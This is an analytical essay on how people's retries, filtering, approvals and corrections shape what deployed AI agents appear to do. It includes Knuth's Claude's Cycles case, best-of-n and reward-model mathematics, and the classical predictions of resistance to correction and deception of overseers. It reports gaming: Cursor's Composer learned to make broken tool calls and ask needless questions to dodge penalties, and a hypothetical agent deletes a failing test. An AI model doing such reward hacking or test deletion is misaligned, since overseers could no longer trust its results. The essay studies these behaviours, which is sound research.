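# Human retrying, curation and approval as hidden optimization in deployed AI agents

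## How people shape what an AI agent appears to do

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that can also take actions, such as running code, editing files or searching the web, and then continue based on the results. People who work with agents seldom accept the first result as it is. They rerun failed tasks, discard bad attempts, reject some of the agent's actions, point out its mistakes, and choose which results others see. Each of these choices favors some of the agent's possible behaviors over others, so part of the skill that an agent shows in use, and part of its apparent single-mindedness, comes from the people around it. How large a part is hard to say, but it matters for older theories about what capable AI systems would do in pursuit of their own goals.

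### Knuth's cycles

In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published *Claude's Cycles*, a short note about a problem that had occupied him for several weeks. The problem concerns a grid of m × m × m points that wraps around at the edges, so that a step past the last point leads back to the first. Each point has three possible steps, one forward in each direction. The task is to find a recipe that works for every m above 2 and divides all 3m³ steps among three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each m from 4 to 16 by experiment, which made it very likely that solutions always exist but gave no general recipe.

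Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's own wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. He also told it to log every exploration in a plan file before starting the next one. Claude tried simple formulas, then brute-force search, then patterns from the two-dimensional version of the problem. In exploration 15 it found a useful change of coordinates that sorts the points into layers. By exploration 25 it had a randomized search that could solve particular sizes, but it noted in its log that such a search would never give a general construction. Exploration 27 nearly succeeded, but in exploration 29 Claude ruled out the whole approach behind it. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution from ten explorations earlier and noticed that the choice at each layer depended on a single coordinate. In exploration 31, about an hour after starting, it turned that pattern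 into a program that gave valid answers for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101 without a failure, and Knuth wrote the proof that the construction works for all odd m.

During that hour, Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, and some of the earlier search results were lost. He also had to remind it "again and again", after every two or three test programs, to document its progress. He then asked Claude to work on the even case, where it had solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general pattern. Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly, so Stappers stopped the search. He later gave it about four more hours. Progress improved once he suggested Google's CP-SAT constraint solver, which found individual solutions within seconds, but Claude still did not find a general construction.

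Other models supplied a construction for even m within days. Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to generate one for even m from 8 upward, and tested it on every even m up to 200 and on some larger values up to 2000. He then gave GPT-5.4 Pro the construction and Knuth's note and asked for a rigorous proof. The model produced a 14-page paper that Ho said he did not have to edit at all. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a later paper about a many-agent system for mathematical research, credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the complete proof of this first even-case construction.

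The even case is harder for a mathematical reason. Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, independently proved the result for every m from 3 upward and formalized the construction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One natural method starts from the simplest assignment of steps to trips and repeatedly exchanges steps between two of the trips. Five exchanges are enough for odd m, but the method can't work for even m, because every exchange preserves a sign that is +1 for the starting arrangement and −1 for any solution. Claude may therefore have stalled partly because the problem is hard, but it also became unable to run its own programs, which was clearly a failure of the agent.

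### Where the agent ends and the people begin

The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and automatic retries. The *AI component* is the model and scaffold together, without any person. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from instruction to stop, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of actions the agent takes in that run. The *composite system* is the AI component together with the people who prompt it, correct it and select among its results. Stappers and Claude formed a composite system that found the construction for the odd case. If Knuth is included, the system also produced a proof.

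The boundary between the person and the AI component shifts as software takes over work the person used to do. Anthropic describes how agents on long tasks lose coherence as the context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up, and how some start wrapping up their work too early. Its remedy is a scaffold that clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff containing the state of the work and the next steps. Stappers did something similar by hand, using restarts and a plan file. When he does this, the resulting ability to sustain long tasks belongs to the composite system, but a later observer can fairly credit it to the AI component if a scaffold does the same work.

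*Human selection* is any choice by which a person keeps, repeats or shows some runs, actions or outputs and leaves others. A person can rerun a task, discard work, correct the agent, choose what to publish, or approve actions, and the first four appear in Knuth's story. Stappers reran the task when Claude stopped on errors, and again when he gave the even case four more hours. He discarded a line of work when he stopped the stuck search, and he corrected the agent with his reminders and later with the tip about the solver. Knuth chose what to publish. Many coding agents also wait for the user's approval before they run a command or change a file, but Knuth reports no such step.

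Claude itself abandoned the thirty explorations that preceded the successful one, based on the results of its own test programs. This involved a good deal of selection, but the AI component did the selecting rather than a person, so it does not reduce the AI's contribution.

When people only rerun, discard or publish an agent's work, they select from what the AI component produced from the original instruction and add nothing of their own. The same is true when they approve a proposed action with a bare yes. Correcting the agent does add information. When Stappers named CP-SAT, he supplied knowledge that Claude had not been using, and everything the agent did with it afterwards is partly his.

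In practice, selecting an agent's results and correcting the agent can be hard to separate. A reminder to keep a log changes what the agent does next, even though it contains no mathematics. A user who refuses an action without giving a reason still tells the agent that it can't take that action. A user who rewords the instruction before a rerun is selecting and correcting at once.

*Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a case study in combinatorial design, gives a larger example of correction. Over five days and about fifteen sessions, an agent worked with symbolic algebra tools while a researcher set the goals. The first phase ended in a documented dead end. The researcher then moved the project to a more promising question, where the agent spotted a parity constraint in numerical data and drafted an elementary proof of it. More runs at the old goal, even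 with careful selection among them, would probably not have led to this proof.

*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI discovery, draws a similar line in a formal model. It defines the human amplification factor as the expected yield of new, valid discoveries from a person and an AI together, divided by the expected yield from the AI alone. The model attributes this factor to three human contributions. Guidance steers the AI toward regions where new valid results lie, verification gets more of its valid results accepted, and generation adds the person's own candidates. Verification is selection, while guidance and generation add information. Different mixtures of the three could produce the same factor, so the factor alone does not show whether the person selected results or added information. Ho, for example, did not edit GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, but he had told it which statement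 was worth proving by giving it a construction that had already passed a great many tests.

Publication needs separate care because readers usually cannot see its effect. *Hidden selection* is selection left out of the report of a result. Knuth was unusually open, and his note includes the restarts, the nagging and the failed search for the even case. If he had left out the even case, readers would have counted one success and no failures. Readers still don't know how many other people gave a model an open problem that month, got nowhere, and wrote nothing about it.

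### Selection and control

The usual argument that picking among an agent's attempts contributes to its competence relies on a broad definition of optimization, which doesn't require a clever mechanism. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines optimization as pushing outcomes into a small target. The size of the target is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one that occurred. The smaller this fraction, the stronger the optimization, which Yudkowsky counts in bits.

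Random attempts can look goal-directed when a person selects among them. Suppose that one run in twenty solves a task and that luck alone decides which. Someone who retries until a run succeeds, and shows only that run, will present a solved task every time. An onlooker who sees only that run will attribute the success entirely to the agent, although the person's selection raised the apparent success rate from 5% to 100%.

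Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides this broad notion into selection and control. A selection process can try many options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only on its final choice. Demski's simplest example is a filter that accepts some elements and rejects others. A single filter is weak, and natural selection is far stronger because it filters repeatedly. A control process can follow only one path. His example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to use partial feedback along the way, and each decision it makes changes the decisions that remain.

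People use both selection and control on agents. Someone who reruns a task five times and keeps one result is selecting, in Demski's sense. Someone who watches a single run, refuses one command and redirects the next step is closer to controlling, because there is one trajectory and each intervention changes what follows. Demski points out that the optimization in a selection process is fairly objective to measure, because the options are there to compare. With control, somebody has to judge what would have happened otherwise. For example, an observer can count Stappers' restarts but can only estimate how many hours Claude would have spent on slow searches without the tip about CP-SAT.

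Demski does not claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. A chess program controls its game, since every move it plays counts, but it finds each move by searching through many. Claude's session was layered in the same way. It followed a single path for an hour, but Claude searched a great deal along the way, and a person could restart the whole session.

Demski quotes an example from an essay on learned optimizers, in which a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people optimized it for that job, though the cap itself optimizes for nothing. An agent's output can likewise reflect a purpose held by the people who filtered it. The comparison is limited, since Claude, unlike a bottle cap, was plainly searching for something. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system more broadly, as one that contains both the thing being optimized and whatever optimizes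 it, and that tends toward a small set of target states from many starting points despite disturbances. By that standard, the random errors in Claude's session were disturbances and Stappers brought the work back on course, so the robustness was real but belonged to Claude and Stappers together.

### The classical predictions

Long before language models could act as agents, theorists argued about how a capable, goal-directed AI would behave. Four of their predictions matter here.

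The best-known argument is *instrumental convergence*, which holds that capable agents will tend to protect themselves and gather resources because doing so is useful for almost any final goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies drives, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in general form. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, considered the argument compelling but mostly philosophical and set out to model it formally. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

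*Resistance to correction* follows from the same reasoning. Bostrom observes that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. This gives it a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. Applied to AI, it predicts that an agent under pressure to score well on a flawed test will exploit the flaws.

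*Deception of overseers* is the prediction that an agent will act cooperatively for as long as its overseers can correct it, if its goals differ from theirs and it can foresee that they would correct it. Bostrom's paper contains the core of this worry, which is that an agent that cooperates only because doing so serves its goal will stop when the situation changes.

All four are claims about the AI component, and they derive behavior from the agent's own goal and its own reasoning about means and ends. Behavior that exists because a person kept asking for it, or kept only the runs that had it, is poor evidence for them. People can also hide a tendency that the agent does have. Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and a user who refuses every request for wider permissions is counteracting one of them. If deployed agents seldom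 seem to grab resources, they may seldom try, or people may keep refusing them. Goodhart's law applies to human filters too, since a person who always keeps the attempt that looks best will collect attempts that look good, whether or not they are.

The predictions are therefore about an agent's *propensity*, meaning how often the AI component produces a behavior when nobody selects. People mostly see the behavior of composite systems of AI and people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) noted that a skeptic could still credit every joint discovery to humans using AI as a tool. That view is hard to defend for Stappers' hour with Claude because, by Knuth's account, Stappers supplied restarts and reminders but no mathematics. Saying that Claude did it alone, however, ignores that Stappers restarted it each time it stopped working. The question is how much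 of what deployed agents do would remain if the people around them stopped choosing, and whether that would be enough to test the classical predictions.

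## Rerunning tasks and keeping the best attempt

The simplest way to select among an agent's behaviors is to run the task again. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2, five runs give a 67% chance of at least one success, and fourteen runs give 96%.

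### When failures repeat

Real gains are smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others, and an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. Suppose the 20% is an average, and the agent solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Five runs per task then solve 46% of all tasks instead of 67%. Applying the formula to an average over tasks of mixed difficulty always overstates the gain.

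Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the gap on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The model's actual solve rates give only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, added only 1.6 percentage points because it mostly failed on the same problems. If the two models' failures had been independent, it would have added 5.

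The same thing happens with agents. Iyengar counted 26 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted agent systems had solved. Today's best models would find most of the MATH problems easy, but plain retries still help them less on the tasks they find hard. A person can sometimes help by rewording the instruction before the next run, though that is partly correction.

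### A filter can do the work of training

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory x on a given task, and let a(x) be the probability that a person keeps that trajectory. The kept runs follow a new distribution:

Q(x) = P(x)a(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of P(x)a(x) over all trajectories, which is the acceptance rate, or the share of runs that the person keeps. Q is the same whether the person reruns the task until a run passes or filters a set of finished runs.

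Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It fixes the bug in 20% of runs, deletes the test that exposes the bug in another 20%, and gives up in the other 60%. Its user keeps every real fix and discards every run that gave up. She fails to notice the deleted test one time in four, and keeps those runs too. She therefore keeps 25% of all runs, of which 80% are real fixes and 20% are deleted tests. Anyone who sees only the kept runs will think the agent never gives up, although it does so in most runs.

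Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns a higher numerical reward, can lead to the same distribution. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over trajectories from the new distribution Q. Training then looks for the Q that maximizes

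average reward − β · KL(Q‖P),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible Q is proportional to P(x)exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward. They interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward happens to be β log a(x), the exponential is just a(x), and the optimum is P(x)a(x)/Z, which is exactly what the person's filter produced.

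With this reward, the quantity to maximize equals β log Z − β KL(Q‖Pa/Z). The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second is zero only when Q is the filtered distribution, so that is the optimum. In the example, ideal training would give a model that fixes the bug in 80% of runs, deletes the test in 20% and never gives up, even with no user discarding attempts. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering, where someone discards an unacceptable output and generates another, as the simplest way to sample from the optimum without training.

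So an observer can't tell from the kept results on a task whether they came from a trained model or from an untrained one whose runs a person filtered. Persistence and apparent purpose are poor evidence about where the optimization took place. But the two cases differ in other ways. A filter needs 1/Z runs for every run it keeps, and discarding a run doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as an email it sent. A trained model may also carry the preference over to tasks that nobody filters, while the untrained model's results return to P if the person leaves.

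Real training only approximates the ideal optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the risks of AI systems that work by prediction, accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early.

Experiments with agents support the equivalence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for getting the benefits of reinforcement learning with commercial models that outsiders can use but can't retrain. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel. A small separate model estimates how promising each unfinished run is, and the software drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones along the way. The method beat careful prompting in all three test environments, which were a simulated shopping site, a set of simulated science experiments and a crafting game.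 With enough parallel runs, it also outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that needs access to the model's weights. The selector here was software, so it belongs to the AI component, but a user who goes back to a promising point and abandons a bad branch is doing something similar by hand.

### How strong a filter is

A filter that keeps a fraction Z of runs applies log₂(1/Z) bits of selection. Keeping one run in eight is 3 bits, and rerunning an agent with a 20% success rate until it succeeds is 2.3 bits. The user in the bug example keeps one run in four, which is 2 bits.

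This number measures how much the person throws away, and it is only an upper limit on how much the filter changes the agent's behavior. The actual change is KL(Q‖P), which equals log₂(1/Z) bits when the person's verdict on each trajectory is a fixed yes or no, and is smaller when the verdict is partly random. In the bug example it is 1.6 bits rather than 2, because the user is inconsistent about deleted tests. Someone who kept one run in eight by rolling an eight-sided die would apply 3 bits of selection by this measure without changing the agent's behavior. An acceptance rate from a product's logs therefore gives only an upper limit on the effect of its users' choices, and the actual effect could be much smaller.

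People often make several attempts and keep the best one, which researchers call best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this changes the distribution of outputs by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 8, the limit is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact value. The paper gives a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Keeping the best sample can shift this model's distribution by at most 1 bit, however many samples someone draws, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in a batch, which is probably the normal case for long agent runs.

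Best-of-8 is a much weaker filter than a fixed standard that accepts one run in eight, because the kept run only has to beat seven others. If all the runs the agent could produce were ranked, a person with the fixed standard would accept only those in the top eighth. In 34% of best-of-8 batches, no run reaches the top eighth. The winner's average position is the 89th percentile, compared with the 94th for the fixed standard. Both methods take eight runs on average, but the person with the fixed standard sometimes succeeds on the first run and sometimes needs thirty.

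The formula follows from the winner's position in the ranking, u, which runs from 0 to 1. The probability density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is ln n − (n − 1)/n. In a related result, Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n outputs beats a single fresh output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for n = 8.

Best-of-n is even weaker on tasks that either succeed or fail. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, taking the best of five attempts raises the success rate to 67%. That is a shift of 0.75 bits, compared with the formula's maximum of 1.17.

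*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay on Gwern.net, applies this kind of accounting to one illustration from the image generator Midjourney and estimates the human contribution at under 65 bits. The written prompt and five to ten rounds of choosing one image out of four each account for less than 20 bits, so in this estimate selection contributed about as much as the prompt. The rest came mostly from earlier ratings and a style reference. The essay treats all of these figures as upper bounds because a person's choices are partly predictable. It also counts the information a choice could reveal about the person, which is up to 2 bits when choosing one image out of four, whereas picking the best of four shifts the distribution of images by at most 0.92 bits.

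Selecting in rounds takes much less effort than selecting in one pass. Applying 20 bits of selection in one pass means choosing one image out of about a million, but ten rounds of choosing one image out of four require only forty images. This works when each round starts from the previous pick, so that the choices add up.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

So far the person has known a good run when she saw one. Now suppose that she passes right runs at rate t and wrong runs at rate f. A share pt of all runs is right and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The share of accepted runs that is right is therefore

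pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this comes to 69%, and with f = 0.3 it falls to 43%. More retries don't raise this share, because the same reviewer, with the same weaknesses, checks every run. Iyengar gives an exact formula for N attempts when the person submits one of the accepted runs at random. The chance of a right result is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ, the chance that the reviewer accepts at least one run. The table applies this formula to the 20% agent, with t = 0.9 for the two fallible reviewers.

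| Attempts | Reviewer makes no mistakes | Reviewer passes 10% of wrong runs | Reviewer passes 30% of wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 43% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 43% |

When an agent gets only one attempt, a fallible reviewer only lowers the success rate, because she rejects some correct runs and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found this with real agents on SWE-bench Verified, where an AI checker that rejected patches below a fixed score lowered the share of issues solved in one try from 32.5% to 25.1%.

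A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that a run is right by t/f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. But if the agent solves a task only 2% of the time, just 16% of the runs this reviewer accepts are right. So when someone retries a very hard task until a run is accepted, that run is usually wrong even though it passed review.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in code. They had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The share of wrong programs among those that passed grew with the number of attempts,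 because the easy tasks finished within a few tries and a passing program was more likely to be wrong on the remaining tasks.

For some weaker models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program that passes does damage. When the damage was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if the attempts were free. If the damage is high enough, it is best to make no attempts at all.

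Iyengar reanalyzed the programs from this study and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests more often. Across 17 models, the rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because the two results concern different rates. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but those it does write are harder to catch. If one model is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, another is right 90% of the time with f = 0.31, and right programs always pass, then 88% of the first model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the second's. The second model's accepted programs are more reliable even though the same tests pass its wrong programs about twenty times as often.

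A second opinion helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight AI judges and 11,015 wrong answers to math problems, and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one therefore made almost no difference on these problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points to the success rate when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

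Both studies used tests or AI judges as reviewers, so neither measured t or f for a person reading an agent's work. The formula still applies to people, though I expect those who are tired or in a hurry to have a higher f than the examples here assume.

### Choosing the attempt that looks best

Many people compare several attempts and take the one that looks best, instead of judging each separately. Suppose an attempt's apparent quality is its true quality plus some unrelated noise. If quality and noise vary equally, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule under simple assumptions that the real share of the advantage is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. Part of the apparent advantage is therefore false from the first comparison, but with this kind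 of noise, choosing from more attempts is never harmful.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that selection can become harmful for other reasons. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and used these imperfect substitutes to select among answers. With best-of-n, the true score, given by the large model, followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the substitute. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Reinforcement learning against the same substitutes also raised the true score and then lowered it, along a somewhat different curve.

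Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, which limits the use of bits as a common measure. If users applied 3 bits of selection and training moved a model by 30 bits, it doesn't follow that training mattered ten times as much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for how much evidence there is about people's preferences. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons behind the substitute and K is the permitted KL divergence. Selecting harder therefore stops helping once K passes roughly log M. They tested the predicted effect of M with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people, and the predicted curve fitted well for both best-of-n and an idealized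 form of reinforcement learning. More evidence increases the gain slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

A user who picks the best of eight attempts applies at most 1.2 nats of optimization pressure, while the largest test by Gao and colleagues, which picked the best of 60,000, applied about 10. Individual users probably lose more to noise than to over-optimization. A company that trains on millions of users' choices can apply much more pressure than a single user.

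### What selection cannot create

If P(x) is zero, then P(x)a(x)/Z is zero too, so selection can change how often an agent's possible behaviors appear, but it can't add a behavior that the agent would never produce. A filter can multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most 1/Z, and best-of-n can multiply it by at most n. So a trajectory that turns up once in a million runs will turn up at most eight times in a million after best-of-8.

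Language models assign almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice what rerunning can find is usually limited by people's patience. Finding a one-in-a-million run takes about 20 bits of selection, which means a million runs and a reviewer who can reliably spot the right one. Few people will do that unless the task is short.

The limit is much looser when a person can save good intermediate work. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 20% of the time, a complete run succeeds about once in ten million attempts. But if the person can check each step and retry only the steps that fail, she needs about fifty attempts at single steps. She adds no ideas of her own, yet the agent would almost never produce the finished work in a single run. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a long, successful project shows what an agent can do alone.

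If a user reruns an agent many times and finally gets a brilliant proof, or an attempt to disable its monitoring, the result shows that the AI component was able to produce it from that starting point. It doesn't show how likely the agent is to do so.

### Training on what people keep

When a developer trains the model on the runs that people kept, human selection becomes part of the AI component. A model that learned to imitate those runs perfectly would produce the filtered distribution Q by itself. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats the common practice of dropping failed runs and imitating the rest as a form of reward-weighted training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on earlier work to prove that such imitation raises a lower bound on the success rate that reinforcement learning is designed to maximize.

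Users can drive this process without knowing it. Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collected such enlarged images, so a model that trains on it learns from users' picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers repeatedly train models on users' picks. In the paper's setup, a user chooses among K outputs with probabilities proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is how much the user likes output x, and the next model trains only on the chosen outputs.

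One round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K. When K is very large, the factor is proportional to exp(r(x)), so after T rounds the distribution is proportional to P(x)exp(T·r(x)). This is the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1/T, even though nobody wrote down a reward. Each round further reduces the original model's influence. In the long run, the model produces only the most preferred kind of output that the original model could already produce.

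Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with small image models and a software filter in place of users. When the filter favored airplanes, they dominated the output within ten rounds. When it favored images that a classifier recognized with confidence, regardless of subject, some kinds of image still displaced others. Mixing real photographs into each round kept the proportions roughly even, and the average reward still rose.

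The later paper *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data does not protect the loop when some of the people choosing outputs are malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed. If users come to like what the model already makes, their preferences and the model can drift together, and variety can again collapse.

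The effect of repeated training also depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are random. If they are, so that every wrong run has the same 10% chance of passing, each round multiplies the odds of a correct run by nine again, and two rounds raise the 20% agent to 95%. If she always misses the same tenth of wrong runs and always rejects the same tenth of right ones, the second round changes nothing. The agent stays at 69%, and all its remaining errors are ones she misses.

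Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, openly trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. An older approach is to filter the model's suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot did with a separate small model that hid those with low scores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why Cursor preferred to change the model itself. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is c, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75c − 0.25(1 − c) = c − 0.25, so showing nothing is better whenever c is below 25%.

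The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. A good filter would have had roughly the same effect, but the filtering now happens inside the model. In a test with no user present, the lower suggestion rate would look like the model's own propensity, even though users' past rejections produced it.

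In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turn users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

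The agent also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those runs never earned a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor closed the first loophole by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward. Both are clear cases of Goodhart's law, and the behavior belonged to the AI component, because the agent kept producing it without being asked.

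Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with with real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get work done and notice when the agent doesn't help. That seems right for broken tool calls and needless questions, but less so for subtle bugs. A user may accept a subtle bug and leave it in the code for months, and the training would then count it as a success.

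## Approving, refusing and correcting single actions

A person who judges an agent's work step by step can repair a run instead of discarding it. Many coding agents make this possible by proposing an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and waiting for the person to allow or refuse it. If she allows it, the agent carries out the action, reads the result and proposes the next one. If she refuses, the agent makes a new proposal with the refusal added to its context window. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or the person stops it.

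When a person answers an approval request, they filter a single action, so the arithmetic of rerunning applies to one step at a time. Refusing an action also stops it before it happens, which prevents effects that discarding a finished run can't undo.

### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. Working alone, it gets all 50 steps right in 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of runs.

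Now a person reviews every proposed step. She allows all the right ones and refuses 80% of the wrong ones, and the agent makes a fresh proposal after each refusal. Out of 100 proposals, 95 are right and five are wrong. She refuses four of the wrong ones and allows the other 96 proposals, so the reliability of each accepted step rises to 0.95/0.96, or about 99%. The task then succeeds (0.95/0.96)⁵⁰ = 59% of the time, nearly eight times as often as without her review. The agent proposes 50/0.96, or about 52, steps on average, of which she refuses about two.

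If the same person judges only finished runs, again accepting everything that is right and catching 80% of what is wrong, the results are much worse. She accepts the 7.7% of runs that are right and a fifth of the other 92.3%, or 26% of all runs. Only 29% of the runs she accepts are right, and the agent needs about 191 steps for each accepted run.

Part of the difference is wasted work, since discarding a run wastes fifty steps, compared with one for refusing a step. The rest arises because a failed run contains 2.7 wrong steps on average, and the step-by-step reviewer has a separate chance to catch each of them. If the reviewer of finished runs checked every step and discarded any run in which she caught an error, she would also reach 59%, but the agent would need 385 steps per accepted run.

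She can also check at intervals. The table assumes that she catches 80% of the stretches that contain an error and the agent redoes a refused stretch from the start.

| Steps between checks | Reviews needed | Steps proposed | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 59% |
| 5 | 12 | 61 | 57% |
| 10 | 7 | 74 | 53% |
| 25 | 5 | 119 | 43% |
| 50 | 4 | 191 | 29% |

Checking every ten steps loses only six percentage points and cuts reviews from 52 to 7, although each review takes longer.

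The spacing of checks matters far more on longer tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) modelled how much computation it takes to reach a given reliability when software does the checking. The amount grows exponentially with the number of steps between checks, but with a check at every step it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes more than a million moves. Separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed each move, and the software accepted a move once it led every alternative by three votes. The system made no errors. The model was given the strategy and only had to carry it out, but it would almost certainly have failed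 somewhere along the way if the software had not filtered each step.

### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the reviewer never refuses a right step, that errors are independent, and that one uncaught error ruins the run.

If she also refused 10% of the right steps, success would fall only from 59% to 56%, and the agent would propose about 58 steps instead of 52. The effect would be larger if there were only one right way to continue and the agent abandoned it after a refusal.

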